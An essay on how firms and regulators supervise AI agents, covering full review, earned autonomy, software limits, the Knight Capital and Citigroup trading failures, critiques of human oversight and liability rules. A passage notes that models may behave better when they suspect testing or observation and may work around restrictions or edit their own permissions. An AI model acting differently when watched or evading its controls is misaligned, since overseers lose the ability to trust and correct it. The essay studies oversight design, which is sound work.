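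The old methods are hard to apply to agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, an executive vice president at FINRA, warns that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. Risk-based review depends on knowing where the risks are, and compliance officers have decades of cases on how brokers cheat or cut corners but far fewer on how agents fail. Ruppert also says firms are exploring surveillance agents, which look for insider trading and market manipulation. If one of those agents misses something, the failure is in the supervisory system itself.

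FINRA published Ruppert's observations on January 27, 2026, with a disclaimer that they create no new requirements, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA may be becoming stricter, since Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that it wants brokerages to tighten their AI controls going into 2027. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority has reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This is compatible with system-level supervision, since senior managers rarely see individual transactions.

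The idea suits finance because most trades have a price, so a firm can usually measure a customer's loss and repay it, and can tolerate a small error rate as a cost of business. A court can't treat invented precedents that way, because other people may rely on the judgment for years. The intake firm falls between the two. Money can make up for a lost debt claim, but an apology and a refund will not restore the trust of a client who has received a demand letter from its own lawyers.

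The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it), override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require anyone to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where, with some exemptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A law firm's intake agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring.

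Singapore's government published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, make named people accountable, and choose which actions a person must approve, such as payments or irreversible changes. The framework concentrates on when an organisation should have a person exercise oversight, whereas Article 14 sets out for a system's makers what an overseer must be able to do.

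### Autonomy on the strength of a good record

Those approval points can change over time. Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a separate document on AI safety, relaxes approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Firms already supervise associates this way. A partner reviews all of a new associate's letters at first, then only the difficult ones, and after a few years the associate signs them. Opinion 512 includes a milder version of this idea by allowing for prior experience.

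A partner might review the intake agent's first two hundred demand letters before they go out and then, if nearly all were fit to send, read one in ten. The partner could then spend time where it was most useful, and the firm would have a reason to trust the agent beyond the vendor's word. Continuing to review every letter also has a drawback, because a partner who has approved two hundred good letters in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

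A record covers only the kind of work that produced it. Suppose all two hundred letters concerned unpaid building work, and then someone writes in about an injury at a building site. The time limit is different and may run from the day the person discovered the injury. The agent's record on unpaid work is weak evidence that it will get this limit right. Even a small change of setting can matter, as when Anthropic's improved vending-machine shop lost money at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it was taking requests from different people.

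The same doubt applies to familiar work when the model changes. The new model will usually be better on average, which is why the vendor released it, but it may be worse at a step the firm has stopped checking.

The record may also be wrong about the original work. Two hundred good letters don't show that two hundred calendar entries are correct, and if nobody checked the entries, the firm will learn of a bad one only after the true deadline has passed. An agent can therefore earn more freedom by avoiding only the errors that people happened to look for. Once the partner reads only one letter in ten, the firm also gathers new evidence at a tenth of the old rate and takes longer to notice if performance declines.

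Another weakness of tests before deployment is that recent models often suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will do better in testing than in real use. A record from real enquiries is more trustworthy in this respect. But if a person approves every step during a trial period, the agent may be able to tell that it is being watched, and may behave differently once the approvals stop. This matters less for an honest mistake about invoices than for an agent that works around its restrictions, a possibility Meyers discusses in another analysis on Akerman's site.

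Supporters of system-level supervision reply that autonomy should be easy to withdraw. The Oregon State Bar and the Alabama State Bar both advise lawyers to reassess their tools periodically, and a firm can also watch the agent more closely whenever its model, instructions or tools change. It could keep a file of sixty old enquiries with known answers, including several with former company names and several with reminder invoices, and rerun the agent on them after each update. If the results got worse, the partner would go back to approving every letter. The firm could also grant autonomy separately for each kind of step and each type of case, so that writing good debt letters would not gain the agent any autonomy on injury claims or conflict searches.

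This reply answers most of the objection about changed models. It works only if the firm knows something has changed, so the firm needs a vendor that announces updates or lets it stay on a fixed version. It also takes discipline, because rerunning sixty enquiries is dull and usually finds nothing. New kinds of work are harder to guard against, since the old enquiries contain no examples of them. The agent would have to recognise that an injury claim is not a debt claim and pass it to a person, and the firm would also need to test that ability before relying on it.

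## The view that limits set in advance must do most of the work

Testing and monitoring protect people only if someone can act on the results in time, and nobody can take back the letter the intake agent sent to the firm's own client. Supporters of advance limits conclude that most supervision has to happen before the agent starts. Someone decides what the agent may read, spend, send or delete, and software enforces those decisions whatever the agent tries to do.

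The argument is strongest where an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly issues twenty $50 refunds a minute. The shop loses $30,000 if a supervisor notices after half an hour, and still loses $10,000 if the supervisor notices after ten minutes. If the payment software blocks refunds beyond $1,000 a day unless a person approves them, the shop loses at most $1,000 that day, even if no one is watching.

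Setting limits in advance also lets people decide under better conditions. Before launch, a partner can ask colleagues and look at past mistakes when deciding whether the agent may write to existing clients, instead of having only a few seconds to decide when the fortieth approval request of the day arrives.

### A stream of small actions

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give this view a philosophical basis. They observe that the usual models of human oversight assume identifiable points at which a person can step in, but an agent produces a stream of small actions. Each action may matter little and none is clearly "the decision", yet together they can do serious harm.

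Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines some meetings, always for a sensible reason, such as a full slot. Over a week, it disproportionately turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but could not see it in any single refusal. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a periodic review would find the pattern only after students had gone without help.

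They propose anticipatory oversight, in which a person controls the agent in advance by writing down the terms on which it may act. This document, which they call a "normative agenda", covers the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must refer a matter to a person. For the research leader, a limit might be that the agent never forwards unpublished manuscripts, and a consideration might be that students take priority over journalists. She then reads the logs periodically, finds what she forgot to write down, and revises the agenda.

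A manager can leave many expectations unstated with a human assistant, who learns them through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the person in charge must state the expectations explicitly. They also insist that an agenda is of little use unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. Where no available mechanism can do so, they would postpone high-risk deployments. They think the record of agents in use suggests that these conditions are not yet met.

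The premise about decision points is only partly right. It fits the students well but not the demand letter, because sending an email is a distinct event that software can interrupt. Every time an agent uses a tool, a program can block the action, but the deployer doesn't have enough people to attend to all those points. Advance limits depend on such points too, since a rule that the agent must stop before sending a letter works only if the software can tell when the agent is about to send one.

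Baum and colleagues also keep human review. A person still steps in, but the agenda fixes the conditions for the handover in advance. They would hold that person answerable for harm within the person's role even if the agenda was reasonable. Being answerable means owing an explanation, which may be a good one, so someone can be answerable and still have made "reasonable efforts" and deserve no blame.

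### What software can enforce

The simplest limit is a narrow permission. The intake agent needs to read new enquiries and open files, but it doesn't need to delete anything or read other clients' correspondence. If its account blocks both, the agent can't do either by misreading an instruction. Permissions can also be too narrow. An agent that can't open the firm's archive of old company names will miss a conflict recorded there, so the firm has to work out what access each step needs.

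Caps limit how much an agent can do with the permissions it has. A cap on each action is not enough, because a limit of $500 per refund does not prevent a thousand refunds of $499. The deployer also needs a cap on the total and on the rate, such as ten outgoing letters an hour. A rate cap also gives people time to notice a problem.

In a staged release, a deployer gives a new agent, or a new version of an old one, a small share of the work before giving it more. The intake firm might start with one enquiry in twenty. An unknown fault then affects few clients, if someone examines the early results and the early work resembles the rest.

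Software can also make actions reversible by default. The agent archives a file instead of deleting it, and saves a draft instead of sending it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that this has limits, since restoring an earlier version can repair a set of files, but a message the agent sent stays public.

The deployer can require the agent to pause for a person's approval before steps that nobody can reverse. Shi and DiFranzo recommend placing these pauses before the agent makes a payment, delivers a message or changes a record. They also warn that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and superficial consent, which is a reason to keep the pauses few.

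Choosing which steps need a pause is harder than it looks. The National Law Review article on "human-at-the-helm" supervision, written by the legal software company Filevine, sorts tasks by colour. Agents may run green tasks freely, draft yellow ones for a lawyer to check, and take no autonomous action on red ones. A person must click before any email goes to a client, an opponent or a court. That rule is sound, but the article puts intake routing and "basic scheduling" in the green group because they involve no legal judgment. The intake agent could therefore enter its wrong deadline in the calendar without anyone checking it first.

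Finally, an automatic halt stops the agent when its behaviour passes a set threshold, without waiting for anyone to agree. It might trigger when the agent sends the same letter twice, or opens forty new files in an hour at a firm that normally opens forty in a day. The deployer has to decide what happens to half-finished work, because a halt between opening a file and entering the deadline leaves the client's deadline unrecorded.

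Buyers may struggle to find out which of these limits a product has. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used tools, but only 6 clearly described where it paused for a check, and only 2 how to recover from a wrong action. The researchers chose detailed documents and could count only what developers disclosed. Some products may have good controls that nobody has described, but a buyer would have to ask the vendor about them or test for them.

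### Checks before every order

Securities trading has the longest experience with fast automated systems acting under someone else's responsibility. By 2010, some US brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, without any checks beforehand. The federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), calculated how large an error could become in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). If a program that could place 1,000 orders a second malfunctioned and kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes if nobody noticed.

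The SEC responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate others. Only people and accounts the broker has authorised may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

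The financial checks have to be automatic and run before an order reaches the market. They also have to count orders sent as well as trades completed, because a program can commit a broker to far more than the broker can afford before the first trades are reported back. The SEC allows brokers to count orders that are unlikely to be filled at less than their full value, if they keep checking the model they use to estimate that likelihood.

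The rule requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that another registered broker is better placed to perform. A broker may buy the software from an independent company, but it may not let customers set the controls that restrict their own orders. The SEC reasoned that such a customer would in effect be policing itself. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can edit its own permissions. It applies less clearly to a small law firm whose vendor runs both the agent and its controls, though the firm can at least insist that only its own staff may loosen the controls.

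Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. This gives the chief executive a personal reason to check whether the limits work. The certificate is only as reliable as that check, as the case of one large broker soon showed.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router's servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital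 Americas LLC* (2013).

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight intended to delete. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

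Before the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and, without the counter, kept sending new orders long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under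 the market access rule.

Knight had a limit that could have contained the loss. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but no software connected that limit to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. To enforce the limit, a person had to remember it, compare it with a delayed figure and work out what to switch off.

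The case also supports the other views to some extent. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for acting on the emails could have prevented the event. Those measures would have caught this particular mistake, but a cap that cut off the router would have worked for any fault that made it trade too much, including one nobody had imagined. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data, and it fixed the problem on that desk without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

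Two of the usual limits failed at Knight. Staged release did not reveal the missing server because the exchange's programme did not open until August 1, so the early stages handled none of the orders that would have exposed the problem. Reversing the change made matters worse because the older version was the dangerous one. Both measures can still be useful, but they need testing under realistic conditions before anyone relies on them.

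The rule had applied to Knight for a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required him to certify that it did comply. He did not notice the wording and believed he was certifying compliance.

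### A limit of $2 billion

Ten years later, on May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong box, and the system prepared to sell $444 billion. The brokerage's British regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later investigated. A person, not an autonomous agent, made the error and passed it to an algorithm, but the incident tested several kinds of limit in one morning.

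The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) distinguishes "hard" blocks, which a trader can't override, from "soft" ones. The order produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft ones. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window then displayed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

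Other automatic controls blocked or suspended about $170 billion more. The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the day, which happened to limit how fast it sold. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about fifteen minutes after entering it. By then the brokerage had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had briefly dropped. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined the brokerage a total of about £61.6 million.

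The human monitors did much worse than the software. One team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts. Another team's system filtered out most of the warnings, and its email about the trade went out twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled it.

But the software limits were poor too. London had no hard block on the total value of an order, though the bank's New York desk had one. The limit on each stock was $2 billion, which the brokerage later cut to $250 million. The FCA found that the brokerage had also raised another threshold during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic and never checked whether the new level was still effective. People have to supervise the limits as well, because they raise them for good reasons and then forget to lower them.

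### Harms that nobody can write down beforehand

Software can check a trading limit by comparing two numbers, but it can't check a rule like "Do not give bad legal advice" that way, because whether advice is bad depends on the law, the facts and what the client wants. Even trading regulators don't try to prevent everything in advance. The SEC lets brokers look for fraud and market manipulation within a reasonable time after the trades, while software checks prices, sizes and credit beforehand.

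Baum and colleagues think a complete set of rules is impossible in principle, because a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, a research leader's agent may be right to decline unsolicited media requests but wrong to decline one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The leader could add an exception, but another case would soon call for a different one. For the same reason, a company can't write a rule for when a contractor should threaten to sue. A threat may get one customer to pay but drive away another who was about to offer the contractor more work.

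The best reply is that software can limit the damage from bad advice without recognising that the advice is bad. Bad advice in an unsent draft harms nobody. The intake firm can prevent its agent from emailing anyone outside the firm, accepting a client or agreeing to a settlement without a lawyer's approval, and none of these limits requires a definition of good advice. An agent also can't disclose a confidential file it has never had access to, however poor its judgment.

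This reply is convincing about access, but a pause before sending still leaves a person to judge quality, and a partner reading the demand letter would see no sign of the conflict. Limits work better when they test a fact that a program can check. Before sending any letter, the email system could compare the recipient's address and company registration number with those of existing clients and block the letter if it finds a match. A registration number normally stays the same when a company changes its name, so this check could stop the letter even though the agent searched only the new name.

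The wrong deadline is a harder case for this view. Entering dates in the calendar is part of the agent's job, spends no money and is easy to reverse, so permissions, spending caps and pauses before irreversible steps would not stop the mistake. The firm could treat every deadline the agent proposes as provisional until a lawyer confirms it, but that would be full review of deadlines. The program that checks deadlines against unpaid invoices would catch the mistake, but the firm would write it only after someone had thought of that error. Likewise, the research leader could have the agent alert her whenever it refuses three students in a week, but only once she knows that students are losing out.

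Written limits can also create what Baum and colleagues call an illusion of control, where documents and inspection records satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Knight had a $2 million limit on paper. A list of Citigroup's controls would have included a hard block on each stock, but would not have shown that $2 billion was too high to be useful. A deployer can test whether a limit works by attempting the forbidden action. The intake firm could invent an enquiry about a debt owed by one of its own clients, listed under a former name, set the client's email address to a test inbox, and see whether the letter goes out.

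## The view that human oversight cannot bear the responsibility placed on it

Full review, system-level supervision and advance limits all rely at some point on a person noticing that something is wrong. A partner has to see the flaw in a letter, ask why an error happened, or remember to lower a cap that a colleague raised. A fourth group of writers thinks the law takes this ability for granted. They would mostly keep people involved, but would no longer accept a supervisor's presence as a reason to run a system that nobody would trust unsupervised.

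### A safeguard that nobody tested

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that an official can tell when the algorithm is wrong, but Green found that most research suggests otherwise (see the experiments below). When officials did override a machine, they often did so in the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently detained defendants whom a risk score had marked for release.

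Green's second complaint is that an ineffective check can be worse than none, because it makes people comfortable with a bad tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The court was worried about the tool's quality, which a judge's discretion does not improve.

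The same thing could happen in the intake firm. Suppose a partner knows that the agent sometimes misses former company names but keeps using it because the partner reads every letter. Reading the letters can't reveal a missed name, so it only gives the partner a reason to keep using a faulty conflict search.

Much of this evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which a judge cannot look up. That limits how widely it applies, because people who are bad at second-guessing a prediction may still be good at checking a fact, as when a partner opens two invoices to see which date is right. Green also cites a contrary case, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His argument is most persuasive when the reviewer has nothing to look up, as with forecasts and omissions.

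He also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular result. This includes both full review and clicking to approve, but leaves out most of what supporters of system-level supervision want. Some of his own proposals resemble theirs.

### The person nearest the accident

Even if the supervisor could not have prevented a failure, someone still has to take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. The title compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

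One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described wider failings but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

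Certification rules can produce the same result. In 2009 the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Elish explains that under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. People do this handover badly, but it isn't part of any certified component, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilot.

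Her third case is closer to the supervision of an AI agent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while the software was driving. According to Harvard JOLT, a law and technology journal, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

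The driver was still partly to blame. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. She failed at her job, but Uber had designed it in a way that made failure predictable. Blaming her is reasonable, but it leaves out the people who could prevent similar deaths.

Operators are not always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame because they had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after investigators had assigned fault. She is writing about public perceptions of blame and does not claim that courts assign legal liability in the same way.

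*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats an overseer as morally responsible if they have the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant facts, and control over their own actions. A partner who approves a letter without opening the file can fairly be blamed because they meet all three conditions. It would be unfair to blame an employee who has eight seconds for each approval and no access to the conflict records, even if their job description makes them responsible.

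### Article 14 and the "liability sponge"

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises an argument about Article 14 of the EU's AI Act by Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden. Civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. The overseer then becomes a "liability sponge", whose main function is to absorb responsibility.

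The Act's division of duties adds to the risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says that only the provider, the company that develops the system, has to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs at the deployer, which has to appoint competent overseers and also decides how many cases they handle in a day. The provider cannot control that workload. According to Harvard JOLT, a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

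Defenders of Article 14 reply that it requires more than a token human. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads it to mean that an overseer must be prepared to intervene and in a position to do so, which excludes someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment. If that is right, a company that puts a powerless employee in the role breaches Article 14 and cannot use that employee's presence as a defence.

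This reading is convincing but hard to enforce. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that an outsider can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could really have overturned a result. The duty also does not apply yet, since its postponement became law in July 2026 and gives AI in regulated products until August 2028.

### Proof, and refusal

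Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that officials presume human oversight does not work until the agency proposing it shows that it does. The agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. It would then run experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the system, to test whether they catch its errors and make better decisions with it than without it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

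A private firm has no council to ask, but it can run the experiment itself. The intake firm could slip ten letters addressed to its own clients into a partner's normal pile and count how many the partner stops. If the partner stops only two, the firm should no longer count the partner's reading as a safeguard against conflicts. Firms that test agents seldom test their reviewers, and this kind of test is probably the most useful thing the fourth view offers them.

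The cost of testing is a serious objection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A three-lawyer firm will choose the checklist, but its lawyers can fill one out as easily after a nominal review as after a real one. A vendor could run one good experiment with lawyers from many firms and publish the results, though each firm would still have to check whether its own lawyers work under the same conditions.

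Holders of this view would reject any use for which proof is lacking. Green sorts decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the work, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. This view can therefore mean less human review of some tasks. Green would ban other uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, because greater accuracy would not make them just.

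In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the AI Act if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. Such a bar may be temporary, and it may apply only to one way of dividing the work between person and machine. Google's self-driving team, for example, decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of a car that hands control to a person when something unusual happens, so it changed the focus of its programme.

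### Making the deployer or developer pay

The remaining proposal is to make a company pay for the harm its agent does, however well anyone supervised it. Vicarious liability would treat the agent like an employee. Gardhouse and colleagues list several articles on this approach, including Anat Lior's on an AI version of *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' actions, and Mihailis Diamantis's, which proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for algorithms. Strict liability goes further by making someone pay for the harm an activity causes even if nobody did anything wrong, as the law has long done for blasting with explosives.

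In the case of the contractor's missed deadline, a court applying vicarious liability would ask whether an employee who counted from the June invoice would have been careless. If so, the firm would pay, even if its supervision was excellent. Under strict liability, the firm would pay as long as the agent's error caused the loss, even if counting from the June invoice was a reasonable mistake.

Both are attractive partly because the victim doesn't have to reconstruct who should have noticed what. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, observes that harm from AI is hard to trace to a particular behaviour. When a person works alongside the system, it is also hard to say what that person should have been responsible for. Under liability without fault, the victim doesn't have to establish that responsibility and needs to prove only causation.

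It also gives companies no reward for adding a token human. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a proposed EU directive on AI liability, by contrast, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" and say no more about it. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

It is less clear which company should pay. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that the companies that create AI systems should bear the cost, because the small businesses and citizens who adopt them now absorb most of the risk. That is fair when a model update breaks something the customer could not have tested. But the deployer decides whether the agent has a send function and which records it can search, and a developer who had to pay for every customer's careless settings would have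 to pass that cost on to careful customers. If the victim could sue either company and leave the two to settle their shares, the victim would not have to argue over which should pay, though a small firm's contract with its vendor may already have settled how they split the cost.

### What current law does

The law has moved toward this view without adopting it. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault. The statute also doesn't change the standard of care. The plaintiff in a negligence case still has to prove negligence, so a firm that supervised its agent well may win.

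People also often read too much into *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because it would in effect make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

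agentliability-eu's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* draws the lesson that "a business cannot disclaim its own automated agent". That is correct, but the tribunal did not impose liability without fault. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so the case does not reveal how much testing or monitoring would have been enough. Decisions of this tribunal do not bind other courts either.

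The European Union has come closest to liability without fault, through its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Bauer notes that it also requires companies to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But it covers only injury, damage to property and lost personal data, so a contractor who loses a debt claim would get nothing because the loss is purely financial.

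### Whether it would improve supervision

Suppose a company's agent causes $500,000 of harm a year, and an extra check costing $100,000 would prevent half of it. Under strict liability, if every victim recovers in full, the check saves the company $250,000 in damages, so the company buys it. Nobody has to prove in court that the check was reasonable. Under a negligence rule, the company has a reason to buy the check only if it expects a court to require it. Courts can examine policies and logs more easily than they can tell whether supervisors were paying attention, so the company may spend the money on paperwork instead.

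If only one in five victims claims and recovers damages, the company pays $100,000 a year. The check would then save it $50,000 but cost $100,000, so the company would not use it. Damages would have to be five times the loss to restore the original incentive.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, formally models a contractual version of this problem. A provider wants to show clients that real human capability stands behind its AI, so it promises to pay if the work fails. To cover clients' losses on average, the promised payment must be at least the client's loss divided by the probability that the client can prove the failure. But the payment cannot exceed what a court will enforce or what the provider can pay. If those limits cap it at twice the loss, the promise works only where clients can prove at least half of all failures. Insurers began excluding generative AI from some policies in January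 2026, which lowers the cap for providers without much capital of their own. The constraint follows from arithmetic, though Bauer's figures for how courts behave are calibrated assumptions.

Liability is therefore weakest for errors that stay hidden. A contractor who learns two years later that a claim has expired may never find out why. Omissions are hard for victims as well as reviewers to see, which makes them hard to sue over.

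Critics also worry that firms would keep fewer records if they had to pay whether or not they were at fault. Under a negligence rule, a firm keeps logs partly to defend itself. If it must pay either way, a log can only help the other side prove that the agent caused the harm, so a cynical firm might keep as little as possible. The critics are right about court evidence, but the firm would still need logs to find out why the agent chose the June date, to claim against its vendor, and to satisfy an insurer. Lawyers would also need them for professional discipline, which still depends on fault. Legislators can solve most of the remaining problem by requiring logs separately, or by having courts presume that the agent caused the harm if the company kept none.

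### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages can make up for the contractor's lost debt, but they do much less for a defendant who spent an extra year in prison because of a bad risk score, or a client whose secrets an agent sent to a competitor. Supporters reply that liability also helps prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay damages will take more care. But a company with $1 million in assets faces the same maximum loss whether its agent does $1 million of harm or $100 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it.

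A person who can stop an action before it takes effect can prevent harm, which later compensation cannot do. For this reason, the EU's data protection supervisor treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind (EDPS, 2025). Holders of the fourth view can agree, provided someone has shown that the person does stop bad actions. Without such proof, they should, to be consistent, reject any use that could cause irreversible harm, because liability would apply only afterwards.

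### Someone to complain to

Even a person who is poor at catching errors may be needed for other reasons. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) lists eight roles that the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify for a human in the loop. Besides improving accuracy, these include giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected, and slowing a system down. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, adds that a person can consider individual circumstances and, unlike software, can be held accountable.

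Fink similarly thinks people are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can offer those affected an "ear", someone who listens to their side. This is easier than monitoring because the complainant brings information that the reviewer lacked. An official who reads four hundred benefit refusals may not notice that one rests on an old address, but the applicant will notice at once, which gives the official one specific fact to check.

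European data protection law gives people the right to demand an effective human reviewer, but only for decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues point out that most systems probably fall outside this rule because a human has some part in them. Adding an ineffective reviewer can therefore take away an applicant's right to demand an effective one.

A named contact also needs the power to change the result. When the intake firm's existing client calls about the demand letter, the client needs a lawyer who can withdraw it, deal with the conflict and stop the agent from sending another, not a receptionist who can only apologise. A senior person should separately answer for the decision to deploy the agent, so that the lawyer who takes the call is not blamed for it.

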